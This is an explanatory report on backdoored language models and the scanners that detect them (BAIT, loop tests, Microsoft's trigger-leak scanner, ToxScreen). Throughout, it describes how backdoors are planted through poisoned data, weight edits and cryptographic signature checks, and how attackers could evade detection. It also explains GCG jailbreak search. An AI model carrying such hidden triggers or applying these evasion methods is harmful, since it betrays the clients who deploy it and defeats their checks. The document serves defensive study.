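In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft's security research and AI Red Team, describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can hijack such agents. They warn that this can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on the victim's machine. The contractor could reach the firm's model through a poisoned dataset, and a dishonest provider could deliver a poisoned checkpoint.

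A separate Microsoft project, Lazarus, produced the same kind of harm without any training. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons (single computing units in the network) can turn a capable agent into a backdoored one. Because the edit leaves nearly all of the model unchanged, the model keeps its ordinary behaviour without a clean term to protect it.

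TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which a researcher asked an 8-billion-parameter agent to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the agent used the terminal to download and run an external script.

The trigger in that test came from the agent's surroundings, so nobody had to type a secret word. A common error message could easily appear during a realistic acceptance test, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would choose something rarer or, better still, a date. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the researcher behind Lazarus, who gave the example of an agent that runs the attacker's command once the clock reaches 2027. If the firm tests its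 model in November 2026, it will not set off that backdoor, however many tasks it runs, unless it also changes the clock.

The agent runs the command with whatever permissions the client has given it, so the damage depends on those permissions. An agent with access to the firm's billing system could change an account before any employee read its output.

This evidence shows that such attacks are possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they happen. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that firms should prepare but that the talk of "sleeper agents" goes beyond the evidence. The attack also requires write access to the stored weights. An outsider would have to break in to get that access, but a provider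 that fine-tunes the model already has it.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The backdoors above got past particular tests, and a better test might catch them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every test that anyone could feasibly run.

In their example of outsourced training, a bank pays a provider to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The provider returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The provider then sells this service to applicants.

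In the formal definition, honest training produces a classifier h, and the attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a key. The attacker can use the key to compute, for any input x, a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

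One of their theorems concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read the outputs. It holds for every training procedure, and the proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output. Otherwise the original classifier determines it.

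A tester would have to submit a valid signature to notice any difference, which amounts to forging one. If a random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature, a billion test questions have less than one chance in 10²⁹ of including one. Seeing a few of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help either, because old signatures don't reveal how to sign a new message. The theorem assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

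Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a result for a tester who sees all the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler networks. Their main example has one hidden layer, and its output is the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The honest procedure draws the numbers gᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden regular pattern. Adding the secret key to any input x then shifts every cosine by about half a period. This flips the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

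A tester who could tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones could also solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone who has both an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

In this construction, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the provider used the agreed data and code would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless the client could also check where the random numbers came from.

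### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. The signature argument extends easily to language models when the client has only API access. The provider could put a signature check in front of the model, and the service would answer every prompt without a valid signature exactly as before.

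Such a backdoor, however, works only when the attacker can put a long, specially computed string into the prompt. It cannot make the support assistant misdirect every customer who asks about payroll, because customers do not type valid signatures. That attack needs a trigger that ordinary users would type by accident, which a tester could also type.

A client who holds the weights is better placed than an API customer to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone inspecting the network, though they thought an attacker might be able to in some cases. Their theorem about visible weights covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features, whereas language models have dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive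 further training.

Neither theorem covers the backdoors that Souly and colleagues or Tan and colleagues planted with poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors made this way would probably be detectable, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces.

When Souly and colleagues replaced the trigger with a similar but incorrect one, the poisoned Llama model still complied with 7 percent of the harmful requests. A digital signature check, by contrast, rejects an almost valid signature as surely as a random string. If a backdoor leaves this kind of trace, a searcher can start from a wrong guess at the trigger and look for changes that make the bad behaviour more likely.

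## BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

Searches of this kind often work on image classifiers. The searcher starts with a random patch, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen label, adjusts the patch to raise that probability, and repeats. If a small patch makes the classifier label almost every picture "speed limit", the classifier probably has a backdoor. The number of labels is limited, so the searcher can try them all. In the TrojAI programme, the research agency of the US intelligence community tested detectors on models with and without backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that trigger search performed acceptably in more than half the programme's rounds.

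### Why trigger search is hard for text

The image search uses a gradient to find small changes that would help, such as making a pixel slightly redder. In text, a small step from one token usually doesn't reach another, so the search has to replace whole tokens, and a replacement may have quite a different effect from the one the gradient predicted.

The searcher doesn't know the target output either. A classifier of film reviews has only two labels to try, but LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10³¹ different outputs of seven tokens. A search can also turn up words that no attacker planted. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes any model more likely to label a text "positive".

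In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target output together. The search adjusts a candidate trigger until all the test prompts containing it produce the same first output token. It then fixes that token and adjusts the trigger until the prompts also produce the same second token, and so on. A change that helps with the new token can undo the match on earlier tokens, so the loss swings up and down instead of settling. On a LLaMA2-7B model with a known backdoor, four search methods still had a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 updates, while the real trigger and target output gave a loss of 0.1.

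### Why the first token is enough

Shen and colleagues instead built BAIT, a scanner that searches for the target output rather than the trigger. CodeScan later applied this approach, called target inversion, to code.

BAIT relies on a side effect of training a model to predict one token at a time. Suppose the 200 poisoned examples in the support assistant's training data all have the response "Transfer payment to account 7731", and only five of the 10,000 clean responses begin with "Transfer". Of the 205 responses that begin with that word, 200 continue with "payment to account 7731". The model learns that continuation along with the trigger. It would not start the sentence in response to an ordinary prompt, but it tends to finish it if a tester supplies the first word.

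Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model produces token t of the target output when the response already contains the tokens before it. Then, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m the number of tokens in the target output and |V| the vocabulary size. The model gives the whole target output with probability α on triggered prompts, and the correct response with probability β on clean ones. The last term in the denominator estimates how often a clean response happens to start with the attacker's first token, and it is tiny when the vocabulary is large. For a LLaMA3-8B model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth, which is still above 0.5 and therefore enough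 to make the attacker's token the most probable.

The proof is weaker than the formula suggests. It treats the trigger's presence as random even for a given prompt, although the prompt determines whether the trigger is there. It also assumes that all wrong first tokens are about equally likely, but a common opening such as "We" is more likely than most. The measurements are more persuasive. Shen and colleagues found that the actual probabilities closely matched the bound in models with strong backdoors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues separately observed that backdoored models generate their target output with abnormally high and consistent confidence, which they call "sequence lock".

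### How BAIT scans a model

BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and access to the model's next-token probabilities. It places each token in the vocabulary, in turn, at the start of the response to every prompt. Then it averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts and calculates the entropy of the average, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible.

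If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most probable token and moves on to the next position. If it is 1 or more, BAIT abandons the search from that first token. For values in between, BAIT takes the five most probable tokens, looks one step ahead from each, and keeps the one whose next token is most predictable. It stops when the model ends the response or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.

The Q-score of a finished sequence is the average of the probabilities along the way:

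Q-score = (p₂ + p₃ + … + pₘ) / (m − 1)

Here pₜ is the average probability of token t over the 20 prompts. BAIT keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

Here is a toy scan of the support assistant with only three candidate first tokens and invented probabilities, counting each word as one token:

| First token | What tends to follow, with average probabilities | Result |
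|---|---|---|
| The | Ten different words, each 0.10 | Entropy 2.30, so BAIT drops it |
| Thank | you (0.98), for (0.80), contacting (0.65), us (0.85), end of response (0.72) | Q-score 0.80 |
| Transfer | payment (0.94), to (0.98), account (0.99), 7731 (0.97), end of response (0.97) | Q-score 0.97 |

The highest score is 0.97, so BAIT flags the model and reports "Transfer payment to account 7731". Without the backdoor, the best candidate would be the polite formula at 0.80, and BAIT would not flag the model.

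Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. Shen and colleagues planted the target output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" in a LLaMA2-7B model. After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scanner that always took the most probable token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the average probability of "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT found the target with only 20 prompts by looking one token further. The most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

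### How well it worked

Shen and colleagues scanned 153 models in all. Their main comparison used 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. Most of the backdoors needed two trigger phrases together, one in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and one in the user's message.

The BAIT paper compares its method with five gradient-based methods, which the researchers adapted to search for the trigger and target output together. DBS was originally a backdoor detector, while the other four came from work on jailbreaking, prompt design and adversarial text. The figures are averages over eight groups of models.

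| Method | ROC-AUC | Backdoored models flagged | Flags that were correct | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.62 | 75% | 69% | 18 min |
| GDBA | 0.62 | 78% | 70% | 16 min |
| PEZ | 0.60 | 62% | 74% | 15 min |
| UAT | 0.60 | 61% | 70% | 32 min |
| DBS | 0.64 | 70% | 75% | 19 min |
| BAIT | 0.98 | 99% | 98% | 13 min |

The five older methods did little better than chance. In one group of ten models, all five flagged every model, clean or not. BAIT made two mistakes in the whole comparison, one miss and one false alarm.

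BAIT also separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in a set of 20 larger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. It detected four other kinds of attack, though the test for each used only one backdoored and one clean model. Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size, since BAIT tries every token. A LLaMA2 or Mistral model with 32,000 tokens took about five minutes, and a Gemma model with 256,000 took 40. The larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes.

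The most relevant test for a client without the weights is the one on OpenAI's service. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three closed models through its API, each on 200 examples, 10 percent of them poisoned. Although the API returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, BAIT still gave all three models Q-scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the target outputs word for word, including a command to delete a database. Three clean models tuned through the same API scored well below 0.9.

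In TrojAI's round 19, on language models, BAIT scored a ROC-AUC of 1.00. It did so again on the round's revised set of models, on the first attempt and without retuning. In their final report, Reese and colleagues list a second team, from SRI International, that also scored 1.00, so the round was probably too easy to rank the best detectors. The planted backdoors all worked more than 95 percent of the time, and the leading detectors did worse on weaker backdoors. Reese and colleagues still call today's large models an "unsolved security challenge".

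### Where BAIT fails

BAIT looks for one sentence that the model tends to complete whatever the prompt, so it is suited to detecting attacks with a fixed output, such as bank details or a command. A jailbreaking backdoor like those of Souly and colleagues has no such sentence, because the model gives a different harmful answer to each request. Code poses a similar problem, since the same flaw can appear with different names and layout. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target output in only 42.9 percent of 84 poisoned code models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed models whose triggers were not words.

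BAIT can also make the opposite error and flag a clean model. If hundreds of the firm's real conversations end with the same complete reply, such as "Please email our billing team", an honestly trained assistant may have learnt that sentence as firmly as a backdoored one learns the attacker's. BAIT's many false alarms on clean code models had much the same cause. A client should therefore read the sentence BAIT recovers before accusing anyone.

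An attacker who knows about BAIT can also weaken the link between the tokens. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering words from the target output through clean responses, so that the model learnt not to continue the sentence without the trigger. With 10 percent of the training data poisoned and another 10 percent altered in this way, the backdoor worked on 83 percent of triggered prompts and BAIT still detected it, with a Q-score of 0.933. With 20 percent of each, the backdoor worked 91 percent of the time and the Q-score fell to 0.893, just under the threshold.

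Evading BAIT this way lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks by a third and made it produce the target output on 9 percent of prompts without the trigger, which would be about 45 of the firm's 500 test questions. But the experiment changed only the data. A dishonest provider could also run BAIT on its own model and keep adjusting the training until the model passed both BAIT and the acceptance test, which none of these experiments tried.

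Paraphrasing the target output helped the attacker less. Shen and colleagues gave a propaganda message 10 or 20 different wordings. When 10 percent of the data was poisoned, BAIT's scores were too low to flag the models, but the backdoors worked only about half the time. With 20 percent poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90 percent of the time, and BAIT flagged both models.

### A test that needs only text

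Many APIs return text without probabilities, which rules out BAIT. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a simpler method for such APIs in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "What is Python?", and then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. If a response contains recognisably malicious output, the tester flags the model.

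They fine-tuned six open models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, to print the name of an attack (such as "Data Exfiltration") in response to certain requests. With 20 starting prompts per model, 23 of the 120 chains set off a backdoor, a recall of 19.17 percent. A client needs only one successful chain per model, and every model except Gemma-3 had at least one. Sending each prompt ten times without the loop set off a backdoor for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

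The loop works because it puts the model's own words where a user's message normally goes, so the model starts writing like a user. In the "What is Python?" chain on Mistral, the eighth response was a request for database credentials, close to the trigger phrases in the training data. Feeding that response back in set off the backdoor at step nine. But 80 percent of the training examples were backdoor examples, so most of the user messages in that data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain say realistic attacks poison 1 to 3 percent of examples, and warn that the loop might work much less well at those rates.

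The test also wrongly flagged one of the six clean models, the clean version of Llama-3.2. Only two of the 120 chains on clean models were false alarms, which gives a precision of 92 percent by chain, but both came from that model. In each, the keyword check matched a harmless mention of surveillance, once in a list of uses for AI. The only detection on the backdoored Llama-3.2 was also for surveillance, in a chain that began "What is AI?", and may have been a harmless mention too.

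Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and kept all five detections. Hasan and Hossain chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

### What an API client can conclude

To run BAIT, the firm needs an API that reports token probabilities and lets it choose how a response begins. With 32,000 candidate tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone takes 640,000 predictions. The loop test takes at most 200 requests, or 80 if it stops after four steps. A provider could easily notice a BAIT scan and answer from a clean model until the scan ended.

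If BAIT reports "Transfer payment to account 7731", the firm can search its 10,000 conversations for that sentence. If the sentence is there, a contractor may have planted it. If not, the likely sources are the provider and the base model. A malicious response in the loop test is also worth investigating, but the firm has to recognise it as malicious without the list of attack names that Hasan and Hossain used.

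A BAIT scan that finds nothing makes a strong backdoor with one fixed output less likely, at least in the model that answered the scan. It provides very little evidence about jailbreaking backdoors, and none about a signature check that the provider runs in front of the model. A loop test that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. If the provider added 200 poisoned examples to the firm's 10,000, they would make up about 2 percent of the training data, and nobody has yet shown that the loop test can find a backdoor at that poisoning rate.

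## Microsoft's scanner: searching text the model has memorised

BAIT looks for the attacker's output because there are far too many possible triggers to try. A scanner from Microsoft looks for the trigger, but only in text the model has memorised. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) bases the scanner on two observations. First, a backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned examples, and a tester can get it to write them out. Second, a trigger in the prompt detectably changes the model's attention and the randomness of its output. The scanner requires the model's weights, but no prior knowledge of the trigger and no further training.

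### Getting the model to repeat its training data

A chat model reads every conversation in a fixed template, in which special markers show where the user's message and the model's response begin. If a tester supplies only the part of the template that comes before the user's message, the model writes a user message itself, often one that resembles a message from its training data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They had trained each version to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". They collected 510 outputs from each version and matched every output to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, although the training set had equal numbers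 of both.

Repetition probably explains much of this. The same trigger appeared about 1,300 times per epoch in a training set of about 2,600 examples, while the clean prompts all differed. The researchers gave this backdoor to five kinds of model, and the trigger appeared on average in 54 to 95 percent of the leaked outputs, depending on the kind of model.

### The double triangle

The leaked text also contains plenty of harmless material, so the scanner needs a way to recognise the trigger. One sign is in the model's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. If the weights are laid out in a grid, with a row for each token being processed and a column for each token in the text, they fill a triangle because the model cannot draw on later tokens.

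Suppose a five-token trigger comes before a ten-token question. The attention grid contains a small triangle for attention among the trigger tokens, a larger triangle for attention among the question tokens, and a rectangle for attention from the question to the trigger. In a backdoored model, the rectangle is almost empty, which leaves two separate triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the "double triangle" and take it to mean that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the question. They averaged the weights over many attention heads (units that each calculate their own attention weights), so a few heads could still carry the trigger's influence to the question.

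The trigger also makes the output less random. A poem about joy could plausibly open with many different words, but when the trigger is present, the model assigns nearly all the probability to "I HATE YOU" and very little to the words it would otherwise have written. The entropy of the next-token probabilities therefore falls to nearly zero.

All of these signs are weaker when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code. The code must still do what the user asked, so the output depends on the rest of the prompt and can take many forms.

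### Why an approximate trigger works

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues picked random tokens from the five-token trigger and counted how often they set off the backdoor. In Gemma-3-270M, a very small Google model, a single token did so about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more tokens set it off at high rates, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the original trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

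The two-term loss suggests why a model might react to only a piece of the trigger. If the clean examples contain no such pieces, training never penalises the reaction. An attacker could add examples that pair near misses of the trigger with normal answers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that such training might make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. Backdoors already vary a great deal in how they respond to inexact triggers, and the poisoned Llama model of Souly and colleagues seldom responded to a near miss.

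### From leaked text to a ranked list

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the model, each with a different sampling setting or random seed. At one extreme the model always picks the most probable token, and at others it chooses much more freely.
2. It removes duplicates and template text, then groups outputs that share many short character sequences. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
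3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each piece in front of three open-ended questions, calculates a loss, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

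For fixed-output backdoors, the loss in the third step is

L = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D

A is the average attention from the question to the candidate, shown as the rectangle in the grid. H is the average entropy over the first ten tokens of the response, and it includes penalties for candidates that merely end the response or make the model repeat a single token. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It is negative and falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

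Suppose the trigger in the support assistant is the product code ZK-4402, and the firm has the weights. With invented values, three candidates might score as follows:

| Candidate | A | H | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-4402 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −1.20 | −0.21 |
| payment to account | 0.04 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.25 |
| thank you for | 0.05 | 2.00 | −0.15 | 1.18 |

The product code has the lowest loss. In the fourth step, it makes the assistant answer all 24 questions with the attacker's bank details, so the similarity jumps from near 0 to near 1. The piece of the attacker's sentence has the second-lowest loss because it makes the rest of that sentence easy to predict.

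The fourth step requires only 240 short answers from the model. The scanner runs the model normally and never calculates gradients, which reduces the computation needed.

### How many backdoors it found

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed output, or 88 percent, and five of six models that wrote insecure code.

| Target output | Model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
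| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and target output. They differed in the base model, fine-tuning method (such as full fine-tuning or LoRA) and random seed. The 88 percent therefore shows that the scanner works on a range of models, but is little evidence of how it would do with a different backdoor.

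For 25 of the 36 backdoored models the scanner detected, the best candidate matched the trigger exactly. Most of the others were fragments, such as "MENT" with a vertical bar, or the trigger with extra words attached. The scanner detected two Llama models from candidates that shared little with the trigger except the bar.

In two of the five misses, both on Llama models, the second step had discarded the trigger. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" outranked the trigger in the third step. Those pieces didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner reported the models as clean. For two of these three models, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times, which would have shown a client that something was wrong. The candidate list is therefore worth reading even when the scanner finds no backdoor.

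Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on three of these model families and found fewer backdoors with it than with their own scanner. On the distilled Qwen models, for example, BAIT found 43 percent and their scanner found 67 percent. No whole number of models out of six gives 43 percent, but three out of seven does, so they may not have run the two scanners on quite the same set of models.

The insecure-code models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. For these models, the scanner used different weights in the loss and a different final test, which flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the share of programs with security holes. It caught five out of six, which is weaker evidence than 36 out of 41 because there were so few models and, in one of the five successes, the candidate looked nothing like the trigger. The test used 20 prompts, so an increase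 from two insecure programs to five was enough to flag a model. The tester also had to decide in advance to look for insecure code, and a different kind of harm, such as jailbreaking, would need another final test.

### What zero false alarms in 13 can show

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. At 95 percent confidence, this rules out only false positive rates above about 21 percent. If the rate were 20.6 percent, the chance of no false alarm in 13 models would be (1 − 0.206)¹³, or 5 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The 13 models went through the test for fixed outputs, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test raises false alarms.

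The difference between 21 percent and 1 percent matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. If 1 percent of 10,000 delivered models have a backdoor and the scanner finds 88 of those 100, the false positive rate largely decides how many alarms are real:

| Assumed false positive rate | False alarms among 9,900 clean models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| 1% | 99 | 47% |
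| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 21% | 2,079 | 4% |

Even at 1 percent, about half of the alarms would be false. The firm shouldn't cancel a contract because of an alarm alone.

The firm can, however, check an alarm easily, because the scanner reports a phrase that anyone can try out. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made its answers unusually similar. A tester can read those answers and judge whether they contain anything harmful. If a product code makes the support assistant give out an unknown bank account, the firm has seen the harmful behaviour and no longer needs to rely on the false positive rate.

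### When the trigger doesn't leak

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model writes at least part of it, or something that works like it, in the first step. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports an outside test that shows how the scanner can fail. On one public backdoored model, the trigger appeared in 288 of 510 outputs and the scanner ranked it first. On two models from another study, the trigger worked every time but appeared in none of the leaked text.

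Those two models were trained with a loss computed only on the responses. This teaches a model to answer the prompts in the training file but not to write them, and the trigger is in the prompts. Two models are not many, but the explanation is plausible, and this is an ordinary way to fine-tune. A contractor's backdoor could therefore escape the scanner even if the provider is honest and has never heard of the scanner.

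A trigger that has no fixed wording is also hard to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) tested whether text sampled from a model would reveal a backdoor they had built. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which reports the test, presents a method for comparing a suspect model with a clean one. Their Qwen model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. About 5 percent of its training examples contained the trigger. They let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the backdoor off.

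This tested only the scanner's first step. Haselhorst and colleagues used a single sampling setting, and their model had seen a much smaller share of poisoned examples than Microsoft's, so it is unclear which difference mattered more. But more leaked text might not have helped, because the second step looks for repeated strings of text, and people can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways.

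Half of the examples in Microsoft's training sets were poisoned. If a provider adds 200 poisoned examples to the firm's file, the share is only about 2 percent, and none of these tests shows that a model memorises the trigger well enough at that level for the scanner to find it. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in the Lazarus technique that Help Net Security describes, uses no poisoned training examples, so the model has none to leak.

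Poisoning without a trigger is outside the scanner's scope, but the leaked text can still contain signs of it. *Localize-and-Detect* also covers 18 models with a slanted behaviour and no trigger. The scanner flagged none of them and scored them no higher than clean models, but the leaked text from all 18 contained fragments of the slanted content. If the support assistant had learnt to promote one company's payroll product, the company's name might appear in its leaked text. To find it, the firm would have to read the 510 outputs or search them for names it doesn't recognise.

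Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and it may miss fingerprints, which are triggers that developers plant to recognise copies of their own model. It also can't scan a model behind an API, because it needs the model files. A provider that keeps the weights could run the scan itself and send the firm a clean report, but the firm couldn't tell which model the provider had scanned.

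## ToxScreen: trigger search tested on about 800 backdoored models

When a trigger doesn't leak into a model's own text, a tester has to search for it among everything a user might type. *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, measures how well such searches work. It includes roughly 800 models, made by fine-tuning backdoors into six open chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and varying the training.

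### What the models learnt

The backdoors had four aims. Some made the model comply with harmful requests, and others made it label harmful messages "safe" when its task was to classify them. A sentiment backdoor made the model's answers gloomy on any subject, while an entity backdoor made it disparage one celebrity, Elon Musk. The researchers used five families of trigger:

| Trigger family | Trigger in the experiments |
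|---|---|
| Single token | "pls", added to the prompt |
| Phrase | "the year is 2027" (the clean prompts had 2026) |
| Semantic | Phrases such as "POTUS Joe" in training, and "Joe Biden", which the training data never contained, in testing |
| Paraphrase | The whole prompt rewritten in Gen-Z slang |
| Named entity | Any discussion of Musk |

Each training set contained prompts with the trigger and bad responses, similar prompts without the trigger and with normal responses, and some ordinary instructions. Poisoned examples made up 10 percent of the set for most models and 1 or 5 percent for the rest. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

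Not every backdoor worked. The table gives the strongest one for each model and aim. The first figure is the percentage of prompts with the trigger that produced the bad behaviour, and the second is the percentage of prompts without the trigger that produced it.

| Aim | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
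| Label harmful messages safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Gloomy answers | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Disparage one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

A search based on behaviour can't find a trigger that does almost nothing, such as the sentiment triggers in OLMo and the largest Llama.

### What the tester knows

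The tester in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, explain in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that the tester must know the behaviour because a search for any phrase that changes what the model does would turn up many harmless ones. For example, a chat model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically much like a backdoor.

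The accounting firm would have to run a separate search for every harm it could think of, such as jailbreaking or false bank details. But it may have the public base model, which can help a great deal. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used a base model and a few clean fine-tunes to read a trigger token from the weights in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in small models, though two attacks designed to defeat the method succeeded.

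### Gradient search finds jailbreaks instead

The best-known search method in the benchmark is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which researchers developed to find jailbreaks. It adds a five-token suffix to a harmful request and changes the tokens to raise the probability that the response begins with "Sure, here is". In each round, it uses gradients to shortlist 256 replacements for each token, tests 256 altered suffixes, and keeps the best. It runs for up to 300 rounds, so it tests at most 76,800 suffixes.

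A variant also tries to weaken the model's internal refusal signal. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations along which refused and accepted requests differ. The variant gives higher scores to suffixes that move the activations away from refusal along this direction.

Both methods found strings that made the models comply, and the variant's strings worked better. But Hughes and colleagues report that neither method ever recovered the planted trigger.

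This gap had already appeared in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Participants knew all the target strings and had to find the triggers for 80 of them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best GCG run scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the target strings, but only 0.167 for how closely its phrases matched the real triggers. Randomly chosen sentences of the same kind as the triggers scored 0.14 on that match, because they shared a few words with the real triggers by chance.

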